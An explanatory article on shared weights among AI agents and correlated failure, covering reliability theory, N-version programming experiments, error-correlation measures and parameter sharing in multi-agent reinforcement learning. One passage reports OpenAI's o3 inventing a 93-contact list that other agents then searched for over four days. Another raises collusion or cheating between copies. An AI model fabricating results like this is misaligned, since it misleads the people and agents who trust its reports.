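# Shared Weights Across AI Agents and the Risk of Correlated Failure

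## What shared weights, copies and correlated failure are

Shared weights are a single set of learned numbers that several AI agents run on. An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. In most agents built today, a trained model makes the decisions. Two different practices lead to shared weights. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, engineers train a team of agents (vehicles, robots, game characters) by trial and reward, and often give the whole team one neural network. With large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a developer trains one model and customers run as many copies as they need. Either practice can lead to correlated failure, in which agents fail on the same occasions more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

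### Weights, policy and context

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, defines a model's parameters as the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Most parameters are weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a neural network, and people often use the two words interchangeably. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of how official and academic sources use "AI model" and "AI system", cites a 2024 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which parameters change while developers build a model and usually stay fixed once it is in use. So a language model that reads a thousand invoices on Monday has the same weights on Tuesday, and anything it carries over has to be in text that it reads again.

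That text is part of its context, which is everything a language model has available to read while it runs: instructions, documents, messages from other agents and its own earlier output. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. In symbols, π_θ(a | x) is the probability of action a, given input x, under weights θ. Agents with shared weights have the same θ but can have different x, and most of the variety in their behaviour comes from those different inputs.

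*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) describes several policies that run on one network, each pursuing its own target. In a task called Cat Feeder, each policy's input includes the position and remaining lifetime of its assigned feeding request, so the policies act differently even though they share weights. Prompts have the same effect on language models. Two copies with identical weights will do different work if one is prompted to check the arithmetic on an invoice and the other to check the signature.

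Random sampling is the other source of variety. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step, the weights assign a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one and adds it to the context for the next step. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore produce very different text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists random sampling among the reasons a language-model agent may act differently under identical conditions. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most probable piece, and at higher values it picks less probable pieces more often.

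Sampling makes runs only partly independent, though, because every draw comes from the same distribution. It makes runs less likely to repeat the same mistake when the model is uncertain, but has little effect when the model is confident in a wrong answer. If the weights put 95 per cent of the probability on one wrong answer, five runs with the same context will all give that answer about three times in four.

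A copy is one of several running instances of a model that share the same weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses "instance" for a running agent with its own context and treats each instance as a distinct entity, even when many start from one specification. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes differences between agents to their context, underlying model and scaffolding, which is the software that supplies a model with tools and memory. When all three match, Anthropic expects agents to act very similarly.

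### Degrees of sharing among language models

Copies with identical prompts have the most in common. Anthropic gave 45 such agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all had access to a common forum. Even in this group, two agents' contexts stop matching as soon as they open different files.

Copies of one model can also be given different prompts or roles. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio towards a different objective, and another agent that acts as chief investment officer. It warns that if all of them run on one base model, the apparent diversification across 21 methods may amount to "a single hidden bet". The warning applies where the agents judge and review, but not where they construct portfolios, because for that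 they call conventional optimisation programs whose results differ from one another whichever language model calls them.

Agents fine-tuned from the same base model, meaning trained further on additional data, have different weights that all derive from that model. Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined bank that has five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, with separate tasks such as monitoring transactions and scoring risk. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misreads. None of the five agents raises an alarm, and the system reports high confidence because they all agree.

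Models in the same family are less closely related than copies of a single model. They come from one developer and share data, design or ancestry, as a large model and its smaller version usually do. Family boundaries are blurry. In distillation, for example, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which may belong to another company.

Models from different developers are built with the least in common, but they still share a good deal. Reid and colleagues point to overlapping training data, similar network architecture and similar methods of tuning models to human preferences. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors fell on the same forecasting questions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete overlap. Copies of one model scored about 0.68 and pairs of different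 models about 0.40. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.74 to 0.82 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions, but these figures are not comparable with the first set because they correlate the gap between each forecast and the actual outcome. Since the outcome is the same for all three models, even forecasters who stayed near 50 per cent on every question would score close to 1.

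The order above ranks what agents have in common by construction, but their behaviour may not follow it. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that failures were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is, and that an auditor has to measure how the models behave.

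### Degrees of sharing in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding good results. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents this way in a shared environment. In fully cooperative MARL, all agents receive the same reward (Mavroudis, Palmer et al., 2025, *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*). Parameter sharing means training the agents with one common set of weights.

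*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a typical procedure. At every step each agent feeds its observation into the network, which returns an estimate of the future reward that each possible action would bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, with random choices growing rarer as training goes on. The environment returns a reward r and a new observation s′. The program files the whole step in a common store with room for 100,000 records and keeps drawing batches of 64 from it. For each record it computes a target

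y = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the estimated value Q of the best next action a′, reduced by a discount factor γ because it lies in the future. (If the episode has ended, only r remains.) It then nudges the weights so that the estimate for the action actually taken moves towards y. Records from every agent pass through the same store into the same weights, so a lesson that one agent runs into changes the behaviour of all. Once training ends, each agent acts on its own observations.

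Matching agents that fully share one network behave identically when they receive the same input. Mavroudis and colleagues write that they behave identically without this condition, which is slightly too strong because agents in different places observe different things. Designers also commonly add a label to each agent's input to identify the agent. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), one network sets the acceleration of every simulated vehicle, and an index number in the input allows each to act differently. According to the paper, this arrangement could rule out the best solution, though no such loss appeared in its simulations.

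In a partly shared network, agents have some weights in common and each has others of its own. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) mentions a shared encoder, the part of a network that processes raw input, and shared layers further in. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, divide the weights more finely by factoring a table of weights W into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds a strength for each direction. All agents share the directions, and each learns its own mask over the strengths. Another approach trains one shared network that outputs the weights of each agent's policy. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares full sharing with two such methods, one that fixes each agent's behaviour at the start of an episode and one that generates new weights at every step. Designers can also split the agents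 into groups and give each group its own network, as *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in one variant.

Agents with separate networks share no weights, and each learns from its own experience. They may still end up alike, since they usually face the same environment and pursue the same reward with the same algorithm.

A MARL team learns together, so its weights can come to encode a division of labour. But language models mostly learn to serve a single user, as Reid and colleagues note in their 2026 framework, and interact with copies of themselves only after deployment. A result from one field therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other.

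### Common cause and contagion

Suppose a company has five copies of one language model check every invoice, and pays only if none objects. A fraudster sends a forgery with altered bank details, of a kind the model's training left it poor at spotting. Each copy checks the invoice separately, but all five approve it because they share the same weights and therefore the same weakness. This is a common-cause failure, in which one underlying fault or condition makes several agents fail without any contact between them. If each copy misses one forgery in twenty, all five will miss the same one about once in three million forgeries if their misses are independent, but once in twenty if their misses coincide completely.

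Contagion is a failure that passes from one agent to another through their communication. Suppose the five copies share a log, and a different forgery arrives that any of them would normally catch. The copy that opens it misreads a letter and notes in the log that head office has confirmed the new bank details by telephone. The other four read the note and approve the payment.

The two incidents look the same to the accounts department, since each produced five approvals and a lost payment. Rerunning the checks with the log switched off would tell them apart. The forgery in the earlier incident would still get through, while in the later one at least four copies would object. Reid and colleagues make the same distinction in their analysis of "false consensus" among agents, which can arise through a structural path, when agents share models, or a dynamic path, when agents sway one another.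 Mixing models addresses the structural path. For the dynamic path, their suggestions include hiding the agents' answers from one another during the initial response.

Contagion can occur between agents that do not share weights. Reid and colleagues describe a case in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a common digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and four agents then spent four days looking for the contents. Shared weights can make contagion worse because an agent is less likely to notice another agent's error when both have the same blind spot. A single incident may involve both contagion and shared weights.

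Copies can also fail together for reasons other than their shared weights. They may have the same faulty instruction, or the forgery may be good enough to fool anyone. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested whether programs written separately to one specification fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and also found substantial common failure. The company would therefore have to show that five unrelated checkers do better on the same invoices before it could blame shared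 weights for the missed forgery.

A monoculture is a population in which most members rely on the same model or algorithm. If a thousand companies each use a copy of the same model to check their invoices, a fraudster who finds a type of false invoice that the model misses can bill all of them, even though the companies are not connected.

### Two views of sharing

Supporters of shared weights argue that one well-trained set lets every agent benefit from the whole group's experience, and that different observations and instructions are enough to make the agents behave differently. They expect good prompts, tools and outside checks to contain most joint failures at less cost than building and maintaining several models.

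Critics argue that agents with the same weights have the same blind spots, so a group of copies offers much less protection than its size suggests. They fear that a single flaw, repeated across many agents, will turn otherwise isolated errors into failures of the whole system.

The disagreement comes down to questions that experiments can address:

- Can agents with identical weights take on different roles, or does sharing push them towards one behaviour?
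- How alike do copies of a language model behave when their prompts and tasks vary?
- Do other models fail more independently than copies do, and by enough to justify the trouble of using them?
- Do copies correct one another's mistakes or confirm them?
- What passes between copies that communicate, and how much of it is error, cheating or collusion?
- What happens when many organisations with no contact between them rely on the same model?

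## How to calculate the chance that many agents fail at once

The mathematics of joint failure comes from aircraft and reactor software. From the late 1970s, engineers tried to make such software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions side by side. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare parts had long worked well because parts often wear out separately, so their failures can be close to independent. But a design fault is present in every copy. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that identical copies of a program all fail together on any input that triggers such a fault. Copies of a language model are close to this case, except that their output is partly random.

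### Two agents from the same source

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what to expect even if the teams have no influence on one another. Let x be a case the agents must handle, and let θ(x) be the chance that an agent drawn from some source fails on x. In their paper, the source is a population of programmers, and θ(x) is the share whose programs would fail on x. For copies of a language model, the source is the model with its prompt, and θ(x) is the share of runs that would fail on x. The ordinary failure rate, E[θ], is the average of θ over all cases, weighted by how often each case comes up.

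Now draw two agents separately and give them the same case. Once x is fixed, neither agent's failure affects the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over cases gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where the last step only rearranges the definition of variance. E[θ]² is what independence predicts. A variance is never negative, so two agents from one source fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and the two figures match only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

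The extra joint failures arise because one failure is evidence that the case is hard. After one agent has failed, the chance that the other fails too rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. The effect can be large even when no case causes every agent to fail. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which every program handles the same 99 per cent of inputs correctly, and each of the remaining inputs causes between 10 and 70 per cent of programs to fail. One program fails 0.58 per cent of the time, and two fail together 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

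A low average failure rate does not prevent many agents from failing at once. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When the calculation includes the variance in failure probability across inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

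With N agents from one source, the chance that all fail is E[θᴺ], where θ(x) is the chance that one agent fails on case x and the expectation is over cases. As N grows, θᴺ shrinks towards zero wherever θ is below 1 and stays at 1 where θ is 1. Extra copies therefore help with cases that the model sometimes gets wrong but not with cases that it always gets wrong. If the model has no sampling noise, θ(x) is always 0 or 1, so θᴺ equals θ and adding copies does not reduce the chance that all of them fail.

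This assumes the copies receive the same input. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pairs survived 82 per cent of the failures caused by software faults. Many faults appear only when memory and other programs are in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Language-model copies with different contexts could benefit similarly, but only where the context determines whether the model goes wrong.

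### Two agents from different sources

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions produced by different methods. Each source now has its own function, θA or θB. The same reasoning gives

P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If it is negative, draws from the two sources fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which can't happen with two draws from one source. However, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they think a positive one is likely.

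The formula applies to two language models, and also to one model under two prompts if the prompts change which cases are hard for it. When neither agent has sampling noise, the calculation becomes a count of the cases that both agents fail.

A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, because (θA − θB)² is never negative. It can still do worse than the better of those pairs. If A misses 10 per cent of faults at random and B misses 50 per cent at random, two As both miss 1 per cent, while A and B both miss 5 per cent. Littlewood and Miller prove that, for equally good methods, spreading the versions evenly is best. With five versions and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC, provided one correct version is enough to save the system. They found no equally simple rule for two-out-of-three voting.

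### Five copies compared with two models

Suppose five copies of one model inspect software for faults, and a fault gets through only if all five miss it. Each copy misses 10 per cent of faults. Of all faults, 8 per cent lie in the model's blind spot, where every copy always misses them, and the other misses are random. On the remaining 92 per cent of faults, each copy then has a chance q = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2 per cent, of missing any one of them. All five miss a fault with probability

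0.08 + 0.92q⁵ ≈ 0.08.

If the five copies failed independently, the chance that all of them miss would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The true figure is about 8 per cent, which is about 8,000 times higher. Adding a second copy cuts the joint miss rate from 10 per cent to 8.04 per cent, which is almost all the benefit. The next three copies together cut it by about 0.04 percentage points more.

Replace the copies with two different models, each with the same 10 per cent miss rate and an 8 per cent blind spot, and let the blind spots overlap on 3 per cent of faults. Both models always miss the faults in the overlap. Another 10 per cent of faults lie in just one blind spot, and the other model misses those with chance q. On the remaining 87 per cent both have to miss by chance:

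0.03 + 0.10q + 0.87q² ≈ 0.033.

| Inspectors | All miss | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 10% |
| Two copies of one model | 8.04% | 1% |
| Five copies of one model | 8.00% | 0.001% |
| Two models, blind spots overlap on 3% of faults | 3.3% | 1% |
| Two models, blind spots do not overlap | 0.4% | 1% |

The last row is an example of Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance. Two models do better than five copies here because the overlap between the models' blind spots is well below 8 per cent. If their blind spots coincided completely, the second model would help no more than a second copy of the first.

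### The test with 27 programs

The theory leaves open how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson measured the effect in the experiment already mentioned, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to read radar points, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared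 241 output values with those of a trusted reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of inputs with two or more failures if the programs failed independently. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain the difference.

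Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined at that stage appeared in programs from both universities. One occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, where the programmers tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson suggested that the programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem, where θ(x) is high, or that common faults are the ones most likely to survive testing. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

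The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. His *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990) describes a stricter process that isolates the teams and requires their work to be diverse. The critics also cited a UCLA study of six programs, which had only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

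Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make two programs fail together. They added that both experiments had used the same isolation rules, and that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms in such detail that its six programs shared practically one design. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs developed by methods close to UCLA's and had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The reply is convincing on independence because the critics had no statistical test of their own to counter it.

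Majority voting still reduced failures on average in Knight and Leveson's data, even though the programs did not fail independently. Single programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while groups of three using a majority vote failed 0.4 times in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues stress that these are averages, and that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification and the same number of tests. Two or more of the 48 programs failed on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Among the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Each combination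 of coding tool, model and programming language produced only one program, so the experiment does not show how much more often repeated runs of one combination would have failed together.

### Correlation and the effective number of agents

Researchers who compare language models usually summarise joint failure with the pairwise error correlation, ρ, the measure of overlap already quoted for forecasting models. Score each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. For two agents with the same error rate p,

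ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation between two agents' failures, ρ, is 0 if they fail independently. For copies of the same model, the numerator of ρ is Eckhardt and Lee's Var(θ). In the example above, ρ is 0.0704/0.09, or about 0.78, for two copies and about 0.25 for the two models whose blind spots partly overlap.

A related measure converts ρ into a number of agents. Suppose N agents each estimate a quantity, with errors of variance σ² and correlation ρ between every pair. The error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. An average of M independent agents would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

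M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the effective number of agents approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.78, five copies count as 1.21 independent agents, and adding more copies can't raise that above 1.28. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* applies the formula to copies that make forecasts. Their effective number stayed near 1.4 as the group grew from 5 to 40, though the paper treats this measure only as a proxy for how a market combines forecasts.

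The effective number describes how well averaging reduces ordinary error, but using it to estimate the chance of rare joint failures can give a badly wrong answer. If ten copies are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, share a blind spot that makes them all wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and otherwise make independent errors, then ρ is 0.09 and the effective number is 5.5. Five and a half independent agents would all be wrong about three times in a million, but these ten are all wrong once in a hundred cases because of the shared blind spot.

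The effective number also doesn't describe how well a majority vote works. Adding agents never lowers the effective number, but it can make a majority vote less accurate, because a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer on any case where θ is above one half. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises when more are added.

### Why ρ does not determine the all-wrong rate

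The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of cases on which every agent in a group is wrong. For two agents, β follows from ρ and the error rates, but with three or more, they don't determine it. Three agents have eight possible patterns of right and wrong, whose probabilities must add up to 1 and match each agent's error rate and the rate at which each pair is wrong together. This gives seven equations for eight unknowns, which leaves one quantity free.

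A small construction proves that the freedom is real. Let agents A and B each be wrong on half of all cases, independently of each other, and let C follow one of three rules:

| When C is wrong | β |
|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B is wrong | 0 |
| At random, half the time | 1/8 |
| When A and B are both wrong or both right | 1/4 |

Under every rule, each agent is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of cases. Two independent agents would also be wrong together on a quarter of cases, so ρ is zero under every rule. Yet depending on the rule, all three agents may be wrong together on a quarter of cases or on none. Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, individual and pairwise error rates do not determine β.

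Copies cannot produce this table, because zero correlation between copies means that θ is the same on every case, which fixes β at 1/8. When ρ is above zero, however, it does not determine β, even for copies. For example, the earlier copies that miss 10 per cent of faults with ρ = 0.78 might have no absolute blind spot. Instead, 12.4 per cent of faults might be hard, with each copy missing a hard fault 80.4 per cent of the time and never missing any other. The miss rate and ρ would be the same as before, but 4.2 per cent of faults would be missed by all of five copies and 0.16 per cent by all of twenty, compared with 8 per cent in both cases with the blind spot. Someone who knew only the miss rate and ρ could not tell whether more copies were worth buying.

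The usual shortcut is to fit a bell-curve model of shared difficulty to ρ and use it to estimate β. Chen shows that this model's prediction falls towards zero as the group grows, but if the group shares a blind spot, the true rate never falls below the size of that blind spot. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong together about two and a half times as often as the bell-curve model predicted.

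### The limit on choosing among answers

β also sets a ceiling on what a group can achieve. Consider any rule that outputs one of the agents' own answers: a vote, a program that picks the most suitable model for each question, or a cascade that asks a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one when the first seems unsure. On a share β of cases there is no right answer among the candidates, so the rule is wrong whichever one it picks. It can therefore be right at most 1 − β of the time. To reach that ceiling, it would have to recognise a right answer whenever any agent gave one.

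If the best single agent is right with probability a, choosing among the agents' answers can raise accuracy by at most 1 − β − a. In the inspection example, one copy catches 90 per cent of faults, and five copies can catch at most 92 per cent, however the company chooses among their verdicts. The two models with partly overlapping blind spots could reach 96.7 per cent. This ceiling does not apply to a procedure that produces a new answer, such as averaging. If one estimate is too high and another is too low, their average can be right even though both were wrong.

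β cannot be calculated from ρ, so the reliable way to find β is to run the whole group on cases with known answers and count how often every agent fails. This takes many cases when joint failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 cases without failure before testers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand, and about 46,000 for once in ten thousand. The same calculation applies to a group of agents if a failure means that all of them are wrong. The test cases also have to resemble the ones the agents will meet in use, because the count will not include joint failures on kinds of cases that were never tested.

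## The case for running many agents on one set of weights

Agents in a team have to learn mostly the same skills. Every vehicle in a fleet must brake, keep its lane and judge gaps, whatever its route, and if the vehicles train alone, each has to learn these skills from its own mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to behave more differently from one another, but they still defend sharing weights in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that without sharing, training has to search a much larger space of weights, which may be wasteful because agents don't need to behave differently all the time.

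Supporters make a similar argument about language models. They say a company that has found the best model for its work, tested it and learned its quirks should use it wherever it can, and rely on prompts and tools for variety.

### How a team trains one policy

The Q-learning procedure described earlier trains a network to estimate future reward. Another common family of methods adjusts the policy directly. With n agents, a round of training goes as follows:

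1. Every agent loads the current weights θ.
2. Each agent acts for T steps on its own observations, while the program records every observation x, action a and reward.
3. For each record, the program calculates an advantage A, which is how much better things turned out than it expected from that situation.
4. It pools the records of all the agents and moves the weights in the direction

g = (1/nT) Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢₜ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ),

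which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

5. Every agent loads the new weights, and the next round begins.

If the agents had separate networks, each network would learn only from its own agent's T records. With ten agents acting for 1,000 steps each, a shared network learns from 10,000 records per round, and each separate network from 1,000. Mavroudis and colleagues write that sharing effectively multiplies the batch of training data by the number of matching agents, which can make training faster and more stable when the interactions between agents are simple. The real gain is usually smaller than tenfold because teammates see many of the same events, and a network learns less from ten records of one ambush than from records of ten different ambushes.

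The number of weights also stays the same as the team grows. Ten separate networks of 100,000 weights each need a million in total, while a shared network needs 100,000 for any number of agents. An eleventh agent can load the existing weights and start with everything the first ten have learned. This is easy only if the network has no fixed list of agents. If each agent's input includes its own index number, for example, the new agent needs a number that did not appear in training.

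Sharing weights may also ease a problem specific to teams. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Hari and colleagues, 2020) describes two learners, Alice and Bob, who have to work together. Alice adapts to Bob's behaviour, Bob adapts to hers, and by then what Alice learned about Bob is out of date. In the paper's mathematical model, learning time depends on how quickly information about one agent's policy reaches the others. The model sets this speed to its maximum for parameter sharing, because agents with one policy are always up to date about one another. On that assumption, the slowdown nearly disappears. The model does not account for any harm from agents making conflicting updates to the shared weights.

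*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* gives a more cautious result. It finds that sharing weights can only shrink the set of team policies that training has to search. This reduces the data needed by a constant factor, but does not change how that amount grows as the agents' subtasks become more dependent on one another.

### From simulated hunters to current practice

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1993, Ming Tan reported that simulated hunters learned faster when they shared their policies or the records of their hunts. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer applied parameter sharing to deep neural networks in 2017, as did Chu and Ye. Yu, Velu and colleagues helped make it a standard choice with *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021). They used PPO, a popular method that limits how far each update can move a policy, to train teams on shared networks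 wherever the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions. Their version, MAPPO, matched or beat more specialised methods on most of their tests.

Engineers still begin with shared weights in 2026. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* uses them for simulated vehicles because the vehicles all have the same dynamics. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) runs five game characters on one policy and justifies this by the reduced computation. For teams of language models, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, call a single model with a different prompt for each role "a predominant approach".

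### Identity labels and what they guarantee

Agents that share one policy can still do different jobs if the policy receives the identity labels mentioned earlier, a technique called agent indication. Terry and colleagues proved that a policy with such labels can represent any set of individual policies, including the best ones.

The proof is short. Suppose the best policy for agent i is πᵢ, which chooses actions from an observation x. Replace x with the pair (x, i), so that no two agents ever have the same input. Now define one policy π that reads the label and follows the matching rule:

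π(a | x, i) = πᵢ(a | x).

Every agent then acts exactly as it would have with its own best policy. If the agents' observations or actions differ in size, engineers can pad the shorter ones with blanks until all match, and each agent ignores the actions it can't take. Without labels, the result fails when, for example, two agents with identical views have to do different things.

The result holds only if the labels are reliable and the network is large enough to represent all the separate policies at once. The construction by Terry and colleagues shows only that the policy π exists, not that training will find it, although they write that these methods allow a team to *learn* optimal policies. Training can fall short of π when agents need opposite changes to the same weights. *GradPS*, for example, describes neurons that learn almost nothing because the updates from different agents cancel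 out.

In a later version of their paper, Terry and colleagues compared ways of adding labels to agents whose observations are images. The choice of method mattered a lot. In the game Prospector, whose agents have different observations and actions, the ten best training set-ups earned between 2.4 and 40.1 points, and the top three all used the same type of label. But a shared network can learn poorly even when it has the labels it needs. In Pong, where −21 means losing every point, even the best set-up scored only −18.5 against the game's built-in opponent.

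### When sharing wins and when it loses

The most striking results in favour of sharing come from Yu and colleagues, who used MAPPO to compare shared and separate networks in StarCraft II battles where each unit is a separate agent. The shared networks won more often on all ten maps selected for the comparison. On easy maps the gap was tiny, 100 against 99.1 per cent. With five marines against six, the shared network won 89 per cent of battles and the separate ones 44. On the map MMM2, the figures were 91 and 13 per cent, even though that team contains several types of unit. The comparison does not show whether separate networks would have caught up with more training.

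Terry and colleagues had earlier tried eleven learning algorithms on three tasks, in which agents surround moving targets, gather food while avoiding poison, or carry a package on several pairs of robot legs. Every algorithm did worse when the agents learned independently. The paper's best-known figure, a 44-fold increase in reward, compares newer algorithms that use sharing with older ones that also used it, so it doesn't measure the benefit of sharing.

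A broader comparison, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), found a less dramatic advantage. It tested nine algorithms and found higher average returns with shared weights in every group of tasks except very simple matrix games. The differences in these averages did not appear statistically significant, although some individual gains did. Sharing helped most where rewards were rare, plausibly because the whole team can learn from one agent's lucky success.

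In *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained teams with separate, partly shared and fully shared weights on tasks chosen to require different amounts of specialisation. They used eight random seeds. The table gives the reward each team gained between the point where the three arrangements began to differ and the end of training. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

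| Task | Separate | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSpread (movement) | 142.9 | 176.4 | **198.0** |
| Tag (movement) | 57.3 | **60.9** | 59.2 |
| DoubleSpread-2 (movement) | **53.2** | 34.6 | 15.9 |
| DoubleSpread-4 (movement) | **192.4** | 91.3 | 5.3 |
| Two marines (battle) | 11.1 | 15.6 | **17.6** |
| Four marines against four zealots (battle) | 12.7 | **14.7** | 8.4 |
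| Four different units against five zealots (battle) | **9.1** | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Full sharing came first in two of the ten tasks compared, partial sharing in four and separate weights in four. On DoubleSpread-4, the fully shared team's score fell from 11.4 to 5.3 in the second half of training, while the score of the team with separate weights rose from 29.5 to 192.4.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on the error in a team's estimates of future reward. With N records per agent, separate networks have a sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. A network shared by n agents pools all nN records, so its error shrinks roughly as 1/√(nN), which for ten agents is about a third as large. But sharing adds a bias that depends on how far each agent's ideal estimates differ from the best single set for everyone. More data reduces the sampling error but not the bias, so sharing should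 help most when data is scarce and agents have similar jobs. In principle, identity labels can remove the bias by letting one network give each agent its own estimates.

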